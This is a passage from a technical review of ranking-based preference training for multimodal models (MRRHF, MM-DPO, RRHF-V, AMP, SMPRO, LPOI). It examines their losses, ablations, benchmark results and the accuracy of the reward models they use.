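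The weights also reduce the effect of a doubtful total. X leads Y by only 0.2, so if the model ranks Y above X, the rank loss applies a small correction. The cross-entropy term has no such weight, so if X has the highest total in the list, this term trains the model to reproduce X at full strength, however small its lead.

### The ablation of the weights

When Lin and colleagues removed the weights, the average training reward fell from 0.67 to 0.53 and the average number of different answers from 6.55 to 2.62. The restored images scored worse too:

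| Version | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA+ | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.62 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 3.82 |
| MRRHF without gap weights | 63.22 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 3.60 |
| MRRHF | 71.43 | 0.710 | 0.730 | 4.41 |

Without the weights, the model ended below its starting point on three of the four measures. However, the ablation may have changed two things at once. Removing the weights treats all pairs alike, and if typical gaps are below 1, it also makes the whole rank loss stronger relative to the cross-entropy. In the A, B, C example, the weights halve the rank loss. A version that gave every pair the average weight would separate the two effects, but Lin and colleagues did not include one. They also report only one result per version, so the variation between runs is unknown.

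Nor is the training reward a dependable guide to the final images. The version without weights earned more reward than the original RRHF, 0.53 against 0.40, yet its MUSIQ score was slightly lower. (The supplement's text puts MRRHF's own lead over RRHF at 0.19, although the rewards in its table differ by 0.27.)

### Reward gaps in MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses reward gaps, but with human rankings and DPO. More than 50 annotators spent two months on about 30,000 questions covering images, videos and safety, and produced over 120,000 comparisons. They scored each answer for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness to the image, then ranked the answers overall instead of adding up the scores. An annotator could therefore decide that one serious fault outweighed several small advantages. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotator wrote a correct one, and if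 they were equally good, the annotator added errors to one.

The training method, MM-DPO, makes a DPO pair from every two answers with different ranks. A reward model trained on the annotations then measures the gap $\delta$ between them, which adjusts DPO's constant $\beta$:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

With the default values of $\beta_0 = 0.1$ and $w = k = 0.5$, $\beta$ is 0.1 for a gap of 0, 0.12 for a gap of 1 and 0.139 for a gap of 3, with an upper limit of 0.15. At the start of training, the weight DPO gives each pair is proportional to $\beta$, so the clearest pair gets at most 1.5 times the weight of the least clear one. In MRRHF, a pair with a gap of 0.7 gets 70 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 0.01.

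Zhang and colleagues describe their method as adjusting the loss weight of each pair, but $\beta$ sits inside the sigmoid, so a larger $\beta$ doesn't always give a pair more weight. Suppose the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers has grown by 20 relative to the reference model. The pair's weight in the gradient is then 0.012 with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.007 with a $\beta$ of 0.15. Clear pairs, which get a larger $\beta$, therefore have more weight at first and less once the model has learned them.

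In MM-DPO, human annotators determine the order, and the reward model affects only how much weight each pair gets in training. If the reward model ranks a pair differently from the annotators, $\beta$ stays at its minimum. In MRRHF, the scorers determine both the order and the weight, so a confident mistake gets a large weight.

The win rate of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model from 2024, rose from 15.2% to 37.2% on WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation about images. The model's average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, but its scores on three tests with high-resolution or everyday photographs also fell, by between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

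These figures combine the effects of the new dataset and the reward scaling. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues compared MM-DPO with plain DPO on a fifth of the data. They describe the result as a steady improvement but show its size only in a chart. An existing method that sets $\beta$ from the trained model's own probabilities did not help. MM-RLHF therefore gives some support for using reward gaps, provided they come from a good separate reward model, but the large gains can't all be credited to the scaling.

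### Which scorers mattered

Lin and colleagues repeated MRRHF with different image-quality models as the reward. Q-Align, like Q-Instruct, is based on a vision-language model.

| Reward | MUSIQ | MANIQA | CLIP-IQA+ | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Align and Q-Instruct | 71.41 | 0.7094 | 0.7308 | 4.419 |
| Q-Align | 71.35 | 0.7086 | 0.7288 | 4.409 |
| Q-Instruct | 71.37 | 0.7093 | 0.7257 | 4.402 |
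| MUSIQ | 71.64 | 0.6932 | 0.6977 | 3.955 |
| MANIQA | 68.49 | 0.7126 | 0.6805 | 3.981 |
| MUSIQ and MANIQA | 71.52 | 0.7118 | 0.7068 | 4.127 |
| Q-Instruct, MUSIQ and MANIQA (chosen) | 71.43 | 0.7099 | 0.7296 | 4.411 |

The choice of scorer mattered more than the number of scorers. Q-Align alone did practically as well as the chosen mix of three. Training on MUSIQ alone gave the highest MUSIQ score but the lowest LIQE score, raising LIQE by 0.13 over the SFT model, compared with 0.59 for Q-Align alone. That model had evidently learned to raise its MUSIQ score more than to make images that also score well on other measures.

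Combining two conventional scorers helped. Training with both MUSIQ and MANIQA gave a LIQE score of 4.127, higher than with either one alone. But once the reward included a scorer based on a vision-language model, adding more scorers improved the results very little.

Lin and colleagues chose the mix of three because it evaluates answers comprehensively while keeping training efficient. That is a good reason to prefer it to Q-Align and Q-Instruct together, which need more computation, but a weaker reason to prefer it to Q-Instruct alone, which would need less computation than the mix and scored within 0.01 of it on LIQE.

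### The same scorers as reward and test

MUSIQ and MANIQA both supplied rewards and measured the results, which could have inflated the gains on these two measures, but the ablation shows that this overlap explains very little of the improvement. Training with Q-Align as the only reward still achieved 98% of the main experiment's gain on MUSIQ and 99% of its gain on MANIQA. Training directly on MUSIQ raised the MUSIQ score by only 0.29 points more than training on Q-Align did, out of a total gain of about 5. For MANIQA, the corresponding difference was 0.004 out of 0.15.

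But the check can't detect faults that the scorers share. If Q-Align and MUSIQ both favour unnaturally sharp images, training on one will also raise the other's score. All the scorers could also miss the same change to the scene. Lin and colleagues also compared the rewards on the same 2,000 photographs they used for their main results. They should have kept a separate set for the final test, although the best rewards differ too little for this to matter much.

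### Alternatives to adding the scores

Alternatively, developers can rank the plans by the most important score and use the next one only to break ties. HP-Edit's rating scale works roughly like this, because a good-looking edit can't earn a high mark unless it follows the instruction.

Exact ties are rare with decimal scores, so the rule needs a tolerance, but a tolerance can produce circular rankings. Suppose scores within 0.5 count as tied, and three plans score 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on the main measure and 2, 1 and 0 on the tie-break. The first plan beats the second on the tie-break, and the second beats the third the same way. But the third beats the first on the main measure, where they differ by 0.8. No set of probabilities can satisfy all three comparisons. Rounding the main score into fixed bands before sorting prevents this, though two nearly equal plans can then land in different bands.

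Another option is a separate rank loss for each scorer. For plans X and Y, the first scorer's loss asks for X to be more probable and the second's asks for Y. Without gap weights, the two losses add up to

$$\max(0,\, p_Y - p_X) + \max(0,\, p_X - p_Y) = |p_X - p_Y|$$

This is smallest when the plans are equally probable. With the gap weights, the pushes would be 1.1 and 0.9, but the minimum would not move. Training on separate rankings therefore treats a disagreement between scorers as a tie and teaches the model a clear order only where the scorers agree. Developers would still have to choose which answer the model should learn to copy through the cross-entropy term.

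A threshold makes one score a condition for the others. If plans need at least 0 from the second scorer, X fails and Y ranks first, however good X's other score is. Zhang, Lu and colleagues use such a condition in training R1-Reward, a model that reasons about two answers and picks the better one. The reward depends on whether the pick is right, whether the reasoning leads to that pick (consistency) and whether the output has the right format:

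$$\text{reward} = \text{result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{format}$$

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. A wrong pick with consistent reasoning and the right format earns 0.5, whereas a plain sum with the same weights would give it 1.0. A right pick with consistent reasoning and the right format earns 2.0 either way. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the model wouldn't learn to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their ablation removes the consistency reward altogether, so it doesn't show how much better this design works than a plain sum.

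MRRHF could use the same structure, so that image quality counts only if a scorer with access to the damaged photograph rates the content as intact.

### How accurate are multimodal reward models?

Each of these rules is only as good as the scores it combines. Researchers usually test a multimodal reward model by counting how often it picks whichever of two answers people prefer. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues listed in 2026 for VL-RewardBench, a set of such pairs about images. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro are general models used as judges, and the others are specialised reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

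| Judge | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 73.4 |
| MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |

A reward model that works well on one kind of question can apparently be almost useless on another. MM-RLHF-Reward, the model that scales $\beta$ in MM-DPO, barely beats guessing here, though it chose correctly in 85% of pairs on a benchmark drawn from its own dataset. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely its training data resemble that benchmark.

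Much of MSRL's accuracy comes from training on text. Wang and colleagues first trained it on 400,000 comparisons without images, then on 20,000 with captions instead of images, and finally on 20,000 with images. A model of the same size trained only on multimodal comparisons averaged 66.6%.

MSRL's lead over R1-Reward does not hold on every test. For Multimodal RewardBench, Wang and colleagues list averages of 80.5% for MSRL and 80.0% for R1-Reward. R1-Reward's average includes a score of 58.8% for general and reasoning questions, but the corresponding scores in *R1-Reward* average 78.6%. Using 78.6% would raise R1-Reward's overall average to 84.9%, above MSRL's. Gemini 3 Pro scores higher than both, at 91.1%.

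Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a model can rank a whole list. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, where questions usually have three or four answers, MM-RLHF-Reward put every pair in the right order for 67% of questions. GPT-4o got 74% of pairs and 50% of complete lists right in that test, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 58% and 26% for it on the same benchmark. These percentages are rough, because the benchmark has only 170 pairs and the two sets of results for GPT-4o differ so much. RRHF ranks lists of six answers, so its complete rankings are probably correct less often.

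These tests don't involve restored photographs. The closest one is GenAI-Bench, where the judge decides which of two generated pictures better matches a caption. MSRL was right in 75.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 59.6%.

Repeating a judgement can reduce random errors. R1-Reward's average on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.4% to 76.4% when it judged each pair 15 times and took the majority. Averaging several attempts made MM-RLHF-Reward's results worse, because an occasional bad critique skewed the average. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also report that at least one of R1-Reward's 15 judgements was right in nearly every case. Fifteen random guesses between two options would include the right one more than 99.99% of the time, but the researchers see the result as a sign that R1-Reward could learn to classify every pair correctly.

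R1-Reward and MSRL would be awkward to use in MRRHF because they choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Comparing every pair of six answers would take 15 judgements per photograph instead of six, and some might contradict each other. The judgements would also provide no reward gaps, though counting each answer's wins would give a ranking and a rough substitute for the gaps.

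## Do ranked lists reduce errors in image descriptions?

RRHF-V needs no reward model because it ranks descriptions whose errors are known in advance. In *RRHF-V*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a description they assume is true and create versions with more and more false sentences. They then train the model to give each version a lower probability than the one before. They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the smaller Tiny-LLaVA-1B.

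### How to build a list of false descriptions

Chen and colleagues took 5,000 random images from ShareGPT4V, a collection of about 100,000 images with detailed descriptions by GPT-4 Vision. They built the lists in four steps, using LLaMA3-8B, a text model from Meta:

1. LLaMA3-8B divides the description into five sentences and leaves out subjective remarks.
2. It turns each sentence into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. If a woman holds a pink umbrella, the graph connects "woman" to "umbrella" through "hold" and attaches "pink" to the umbrella.
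3. Random rules change the graph to make the sentence false. They swap the two objects in a relation, replace an object with one that often appears beside it in real life, or exchange the attributes of two objects.
4. The false sentences replace some of the true ones. The result is a list of six descriptions, with between zero and five false sentences.

The score of each description is

$$S_k = N(1 - h_k)$$

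where $N$ is the number of sentences and $h_k$, the hallucination rate, is the share of them that are false. With five sentences, the hallucination rates are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and the scores run from 5 down to 0.

RRHF-V uses no human rankings, although the paper's title mentions human feedback. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people correct the false segments in a model's answers. RRHF-V instead uses rules to create errors, so these may differ from the ones LLaVA makes. The replacement rule probably produces the errors closest to LLaVA's, because models often hallucinate objects that usually appear in similar scenes.

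The order of the list is easy to obtain but not always right. GPT-4 Vision makes mistakes too, so the "true" description may contain some. Swapping the objects in "a dog next to a cat" leaves the sentence true, and none of the four steps involves checking the altered sentences against the image. The score also counts false sentences regardless of how serious they are.

Some of the false sentences are easy to spot without the image. In the paper's example, the false description changes the woman with the umbrella to a man and includes "a colorful swimsuit is wearing the man". A model can learn to assign that sentence a low probability from patterns in English alone.

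### What the squared margin adds

RRHF-V keeps both parts of RRHF's loss, the rank loss and the cross-entropy on the best answer, and adds a margin loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{sft}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{rank}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{margin}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{margin}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (p_0 - p_k - k\gamma)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is the average log-probability per token of the true description, and $p_k$ is that of the version with $k$ false sentences. (The printed formula starts the sum at 2 and uses $(i-1)\gamma$, presumably because it counts the true description as number 1.) The main experiment with LLaVA used $\gamma = 0.4$, so the average for the mildest false version should be 0.4 below that of the true description, and the average for the completely false version should be 2.0 below. At a gap of 2.0, a typical token in the true description is about seven times as probable as one in the false version.

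Suppose the true description has a $p$ of −0.8, and the versions with one and two false sentences have −1.0 and −1.1. The order is right, so the rank loss is zero. But the gaps from the true description are 0.2 and 0.3 instead of the target 0.4 and 0.8, so the margin loss is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and training continues to widen the gaps.

This margin is a target for the gap, whereas BRIO's is a minimum. If the second false version fell to −2.0, its gap of 1.2 would be too wide and add 0.16 to the loss. Training would then narrow the gap by raising the probability of the false version and lowering that of the true one, although the cross-entropy term would counteract the lowering. The squared margin therefore limits how far training lowers the probability of false descriptions, while RRHF's rank loss limits this only by stopping once the order is right.

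Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 100. In a description of 100 tokens, one wrongly ordered pair therefore produces as large a gradient for each token as the cross-entropy does.

### What the four benchmarks measure

Chen and colleagues evaluated the models on four common hallucination benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | Answer yes or no: is this object in the image? | Accuracy and F1 |
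| AMBER | Answer yes or no about objects, attributes and actions; a separate part asks for descriptions | Accuracy and F1 for the questions; false objects and coverage for the descriptions |
| Object HalBench | Describe an image in detail | Share of descriptions with a false object, and share of mentioned objects that are false |
| MMHal-Bench | Answer open questions | GPT-4 gives 0 to 6 points and counts answers with hallucinations |

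F1 combines precision and recall into a single number. POPE has 9,000 questions about 80 kinds of objects, and Chen and colleagues used its hardest type, the adversarial questions. AMBER has more than 15,000 items, but they used only its yes-or-no questions. For MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with human ones and considers how informative they are, according to *Decompose and Leverage Preferences from Expert Models for Improving Trustworthiness of MLLMs* (2024).

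Only Object HalBench tests whether the model writes more accurate descriptions. POPE and the AMBER questions test whether it recognises false claims presented to it.

### The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B

| Measure | Untrained | DPO | RRHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER accuracy | 72.0 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| AMBER F1 | 74.7 | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| POPE accuracy | 78.8 | 72.8 | 82.6 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object (lower is better) | 50.7 | 52.1 | 38.2 |
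| Object HalBench, false share of mentioned objects (lower is better) | 26.9 | 26.9 | 21.9 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.93 |

Compared with LLaVA before any preference training, RRHF-V raised the F1 score on AMBER by 9.9 points and cut the share of descriptions with a false object by a quarter. That share fell proportionally more than the share of mentioned objects that were false, which suggests that many descriptions became free of object errors while others still contained several.

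Part of the improvement could come from shorter descriptions, since a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the descriptions are or how much of the image they cover. In their one published comparison, the untrained model described a temple in 86 words and invented two people, while the RRHF-V model used 68 words and did not.

The MMHal-Bench score fell by 0.26 points, which Chen and colleagues do not mention in their discussion of the results. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the drop could be due to chance, but Tiny-LLaVA's score also fell, from 1.56 to 1.38. A plausible reason is that the training data contain only descriptions, while MMHal-Bench includes many kinds of questions. Chen and colleagues list the lack of question-answering data as a limitation.

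The smaller model's descriptions benefited less, even though its F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 63.9 to 77.6. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell only from 61.4% to 58.5%, and the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image rose slightly, from 32.5% to 33.7%.

### How much of the gain comes from ranking?

Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA with different combinations of the three losses.

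| Losses | POPE accuracy | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 78.8 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 80.4 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Cross-entropy and rank | 80.6 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| Cross-entropy and margin | 79.7 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| Rank and margin | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| All three | 82.6 | 79.4 | 84.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4 Vision's descriptions, with cross-entropy alone and no false versions, accounts for 4.4 of the 9.9 points gained on AMBER's F1. Adding the rank loss contributes another 2.5 points, and then adding the margin loss contributes 3.0. These last two figures depend on the order of the additions, because the margin loss adds only 0.5 points without the rank loss. Together, the two losses contribute 5.5 points, a little more than half of the gain.

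That share may be too high, because Chen and colleagues compared settings for the losses on POPE and AMBER, the same benchmarks they used for the main results. With both weights at 100, F1 was 80.8 for a $\gamma$ of 0.35, 84.6 for 0.4 and 82.2 for 0.5. The 3.8-point difference between the first two is larger than the contribution of the rank loss in the ablation. The headline result is the best of the nine settings they list. The average of the nine is 82.6, which is still 3.5 points above fine-tuning alone, so ranking probably helps.

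The ablation also leaves out Object HalBench. Learning to imitate GPT-4 Vision could have produced some or most of the drop from 50.7% to 38.2%.

The results depend on how the false descriptions are written. When LLaMA3-8B wrote false sentences directly, without a scene graph, F1 on AMBER was only 77.0, lower than with fine-tuning alone. Accuracy on POPE was 77.7%, lower than even the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty in such rewriting. A free rewrite might leave a sentence true or change its style, and either would teach the model the wrong thing.

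More images also helped. With images from COCO, a standard photo collection within ShareGPT4V, F1 rose from 74.3 with 1,000 images to 80.8 with 5,000 and 83.9 with 10,000. The main experiment's 5,000 images, drawn from all of ShareGPT4V's sources, gave a slightly higher F1 than 10,000 from COCO alone. On POPE, whose objects are COCO categories, the 10,000 COCO images gave higher accuracy, 83.3% against 82.6%.

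### Was the DPO baseline well tuned?

The DPO model's F1 on AMBER is 64.1, which is 20.5 points below RRHF-V but also 10.6 points below the untrained model. Its accuracy on questions about whether an object exists fell from 72.5% to 53.5%, barely better than random guessing. The results for Tiny-LLaVA were similar. Because DPO training made the model so much worse here, this comparison is weak evidence about DPO in general.

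Chen and colleagues' comparison of RRHF-V with DPO was unfair to DPO. They used the same data and training settings for both, but they had compared nine sets of loss weights and margins for RRHF-V and report no search for DPO. The learning rate was 0.000014, with one example per update. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, but on different data, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and 64 examples per update. Their training lowered the share of descriptions with a false object from 49.7% to 42.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues' DPO training raised it from 50.7% to 52.1%.

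The DPO baseline used to evaluate RRHF-V had no cross-entropy term. Training LLaVA with that term alone gave an F1 of 79.1, so imitating good descriptions, rather than ranking bad ones, could account for much of RRHF-V's lead over DPO. Comparing RRHF-V with DPO plus the same term would have been a better test.

The pairs may have been unsuitable too. Each consisted of the true description and the completely false one, and neither came from LLaVA. *RLAIF-V* (2025) points out that DPO's fixed set of pairs causes a distribution shift, in which the training answers no longer resemble what the model writes, so it collects new feedback as the model changes. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO on pairs of text answers struggles to align images with text in multimodal models. If a false description is absurd enough, DPO can separate it from the true one without using the image.

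### List length and cost

A cleaner comparison between lists and pairs is RRHF-V with fewer false descriptions.

| False descriptions per image | POPE accuracy | AMBER accuracy | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 82.3 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 55.6 | 60.3 |

F1 rose steadily as the number of false descriptions increased from one to five, which is the best evidence in the paper that longer lists help. But F1 was 5.9 points lower with one false description than with none, so the pair version seems to have been poorly set up. If Chen and colleagues kept the weights of 100, they trained the pair version with settings chosen for lists of six.

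The collapse at ten may have a similar cause. Eleven descriptions make 55 pairs instead of 15, so the rank loss becomes much larger relative to the cross-entropy. With $\gamma$ still at 0.4, the worst description would have to score 4.0 lower than the true one, which makes its typical token about 55 times less probable. A smaller $\gamma$ and smaller weights might have prevented the collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude only that the list needs a reasonable length, and suggest that future methods choose that length from the data.

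Building the 5,000 lists took about 25 hours: 6.5 for splitting the descriptions, 13.3 for the scene graphs and 5.3 for the false sentences. Training also takes longer than with DPO.

| Training run | Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA | DPO | 3.8 hours | 35.4 GB |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA | RRHF-V | 6.6 hours | 37.8 GB |
| Tiny-LLaVA-1B, all weights | DPO | 4.4 hours | 34.1 GB |
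| Tiny-LLaVA-1B, all weights | RRHF-V | 9.1 hours | 28.6 GB |

The extra memory for LLaVA was slight, but the time rose by 74%, which Chen and colleagues also call slight. RRHF-V saves memory only when developers train all the weights, because DPO then needs a separate reference model. With LoRA, DPO can use the frozen original weights as its reference.

### Three other ways to make a list

AMP (Automated Multi-level Preference) used ranked lists against multimodal hallucinations the year before RRHF-V, which Chen and colleagues describe as the first method to do so. In *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid human and AI judges because their comparisons often contradict each other. When people compared three answers in pairs, about 14% of their judgements were circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The rate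 was about 11% for GPT-4V, and would be 25% for random choices.

AMP ranks answers by the size of the model that produced them. LLaVA models with 2, 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters answer the same question, and the dataset's own answer ranks first. The models come from one family so that their styles match. In a second version, the answers come from copies of one model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 30,000, 60,000 or 90,000 examples.

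A larger model doesn't always give the better answer, so a program checks the order. It extracts phrases such as "a white motorhome" from the dataset's answer and uses a text encoder to find similar phrases in each generated answer. It compares whole sentences the same way. The generated answer that matches the most of the dataset's answer ranks highest. This check measures completeness better than accuracy, because an answer that covers everything loses no points for also mentioning a dog that isn't in the image.

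AMP also relies on some human work. Its 11,000 training examples include 4,000 with human annotations from the RLHF-V project and 2,000 dialogues for which people picked the best answers. Only the ranking of the other answers is automatic.

*SMPRO*, by Swetha, Meng and colleagues, degrades the image instead of the model. It asks one model about the original image, a noisy copy and an even noisier one. The model gives three answers for each image, and an extra request for details or reasons makes them more varied. *SMPRO* then groups the nine answers by image and ranks every answer about a clearer image above every answer about a noisier one. It treats answers within a group as equal, which avoids arbitrary distinctions between similar answers. However, this method still ranks a wrong answer about the original image above a correct answer about a noisy copy.

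LPOI (Listwise Preference Optimization via Interpolating between Images) ranks images rather than answers. For a question about the colour of a person's outfit, for example, an object detector finds the outfit and LPOI gradually covers it. In a list of five images, LPOI covers 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box around the outfit. The correct answer stays the same, but each image supports it less than the one before.

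A red circle draws the model's attention to the covered area. Another vision-language model then checks that the original answer no longer fits the image with the object fully covered, since the surroundings can still reveal the answer. If the answer still fits, LPOI tries another object. This check takes over five hours for 10,000 examples, but results were only slightly worse without it.

### The losses

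AMP applies DPO to every pair in the list, so four answers give six pairs. At first, the trained model sometimes repeated words or phrases. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DPO making both answers in a pair less probable. They added a term that raises the probability of the best answer relative to the reference model, much like the cross-entropy term in RRHF.

LPOI uses the list version of DPO with one change. The score of each place in the list depends on the image $x_k$, while the question $q$ and the preferred answer $w$ stay fixed:

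$$S_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x_k, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w \mid x_k, q)}$$

The loss is small when the answer has gained the most probability for the full image and the least for the fully covered one. A model that ignored the image couldn't do this, because it would give the answer the same probability for every version of the image. LPOI adds both an ordinary DPO loss on a pair of text answers and an "anchor" loss that raises the probability of the good answer for the full image.

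SMPRO's loss sorts the answers by how much more probable they have become relative to the reference model. Ordinary sorting swaps two neighbours if they are in the wrong order, which is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient. SMPRO uses a soft version. If one answer's value is $d$ higher than its neighbour's, it ranks higher with probability

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\beta d) + 0.5$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 1 gives 75%. After nine rounds of such comparisons, each of the nine answers has a probability for each of the nine places. The loss asks for the first group's answers to share places 1 to 3, the second group's places 4 to 6 and the last group's places 7 to 9.

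With only two answers, this loss is close to the DPO loss but uses the arctangent instead of $\sigma$, although Swetha and colleagues write that the two are exactly the same. For a lead of 10, $\sigma$ gives 99.995% and the arctangent 96.8%, so SMPRO keeps widening the lead on pairs where DPO would have almost stopped.

### Do lists beat pairs?

AMP compared different list lengths on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 2.01 on MMHal-Bench before training.

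| Answers per list | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.69 | 47% |
| 3 | 2.88 | 42% |
| 4 | 3.17 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 41% |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fifth answer added noise. But for the shorter lists, they tried different combinations of models and reported only the best one, while a list of five allows just one combination because it uses every model. This selection favored the shorter lists and may explain part of the decline at five.

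Another test kept the same four answer sources and varied the number of pairs used in training. Training only on the dataset's answer paired with the 13-billion-parameter model's answer gave a score of 2.61. Adding the other two neighbouring pairs in the ranking raised the score to 2.85, and using all six pairs raised it to 3.17. About half of the total gain therefore came from the first pair and half from the rest of the list.

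The order of the answers matters as much as the length of the list. Without the automatic check, the list of four scored 2.79, barely more than the best pair. When GPT-4V ranked the answers instead, the score was 2.87.

Smaller quality gaps within a pair also gave slightly higher scores. Pairing the dataset's answer with the 13-billion-parameter model's scored 2.61, compared with 2.50 for pairing it with the 7-billion-parameter model's, although the hallucination rate was about the same. If this holds more widely, Chen and colleagues made a poor choice when they gave DPO only the most different descriptions.

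On POPE, AMP helped with easy questions but not hard ones. Accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 85.5% to 83.1%. Chen and colleagues measured only 78.8% on this type of question for the same model, LLaVA, before training. Even after training, RRHF-V reached only 82.6%, which is below the starting accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report. The two groups must have tested the model differently, so their POPE results can't be compared directly.

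The strongest evidence about descriptions comes from LPOI. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned with LPOI and with mDPO. mDPO adds a single image pair to DPO, consisting of the full image and a random crop of it.

| Measure | Untrained | DPO | mDPO | LPOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | 49.7% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Object HalBench, false share of mentioned objects | 26.1% | 23.2% | 16.0% | 14.6% |
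| AMBER, false share of mentioned objects | 7.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| AMBER, coverage of the objects in the image | 49.8% | 53.2% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The share of descriptions with a false object halved, while coverage rose slightly, so the model didn't just mention fewer objects. In a test of another model, Idefics2-8B, on 80 image-question pairs, crowd workers also preferred LPOI's answers to those of DPO and mDPO.

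LPOI takes longer to train than mDPO or DPO. One pass through 5,000 examples took 6.2 hours with five images per list, compared with 4.0 for mDPO and 2.2 for DPO. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods after 20 hours of training each on one GPU. Idefics2 then scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench with LPOI, 2.71 with mDPO and 2.29 with DPO. The comparison with DPO is still uneven, because DPO went through the same examples nine times in those 20 hours and LPOI only three. DPO had probably overfitted, since it ended below the untrained model's 2.62.

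It's harder to tell how much of LPOI's lead comes from the list. LPOI deliberately covers the important object, while mDPO crops images at random and may leave the object visible. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues did not test a single pair of the full image and the fully covered one, which would have separated the effect of better negative images from the effect of longer lists.

For Idefics2, the length of the list varied from three to five images. Before training, 6.3% of the model's descriptions contained a false object. After training, the share was 7.3% with three images, 6.7% with four and 5.3% with five. The MMHal-Bench score hardly changed, at 2.86, 2.86 and 2.88. In a separate experiment with half the data, the share with a list of three was 5.7%, lower than the 7.3% above. More data should not make the result worse, so differences of one or two percentage points at this level may be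 noise.

The list loss also helped little when used alone. Idefics2's MMHal-Bench score fell from 2.62 to 2.50, and the share of descriptions with a false object stayed almost the same, at 6.0%. With the DPO and anchor losses added, the figures were 2.74 and 5.7%. As in RRHF-V, ranking seems to work when added to training on good answers, but not as a replacement for it.

Swetha and colleagues tested SMPRO only on general benchmarks, so their results don't show whether lists reduce hallucinations. They compared it with SeVa, which makes one pair of answers per question, using a clear image and an altered one. On a test of open-ended conversation about images, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 94.6 after training with SMPRO, 90.4 with SeVa and 90.7 with neither. On MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, the scores were 63.2, 62.2 and 61.7 respectively.

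Their ablation suggests that the number of levels matters more than the number of answers. On the reasoning part of the MME benchmark, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 240 before training. Training on nine answers in two levels gave 238, five answers in three levels gave 243, and nine answers in three levels gave 254. These are small differences on a small model, but they agree with AMP's finding that intermediate answers make the comparison between good and bad ones more useful.

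## When does training on rankings become unstable?

Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as robust without complex tuning, and Lin and colleagues proposed MRRHF partly to keep training stable. "Stable" can mean three different things here:

- **Repeatability:** training again with the same settings but different random choices gives a similar model.
- **Tolerance of settings:** the results don't depend heavily on the learning rate, the loss weights or the way developers sample answers.
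- **No collapse:** the model keeps giving varied and useful answers, instead of repeating itself or exploiting flaws in the reward model.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. For example, training that collapses the same way every time is still repeatable. The table shows what the RRHF and MRRHF experiments measured.

| | RRHF | MRRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Three runs of one version | No repeated runs |
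| Tolerance of settings | Several sampling methods, two larger weights for the rank loss | Removal of one component at a time |
| Collapse | Perplexity and a reading of sample answers | Reward and number of distinct answers |

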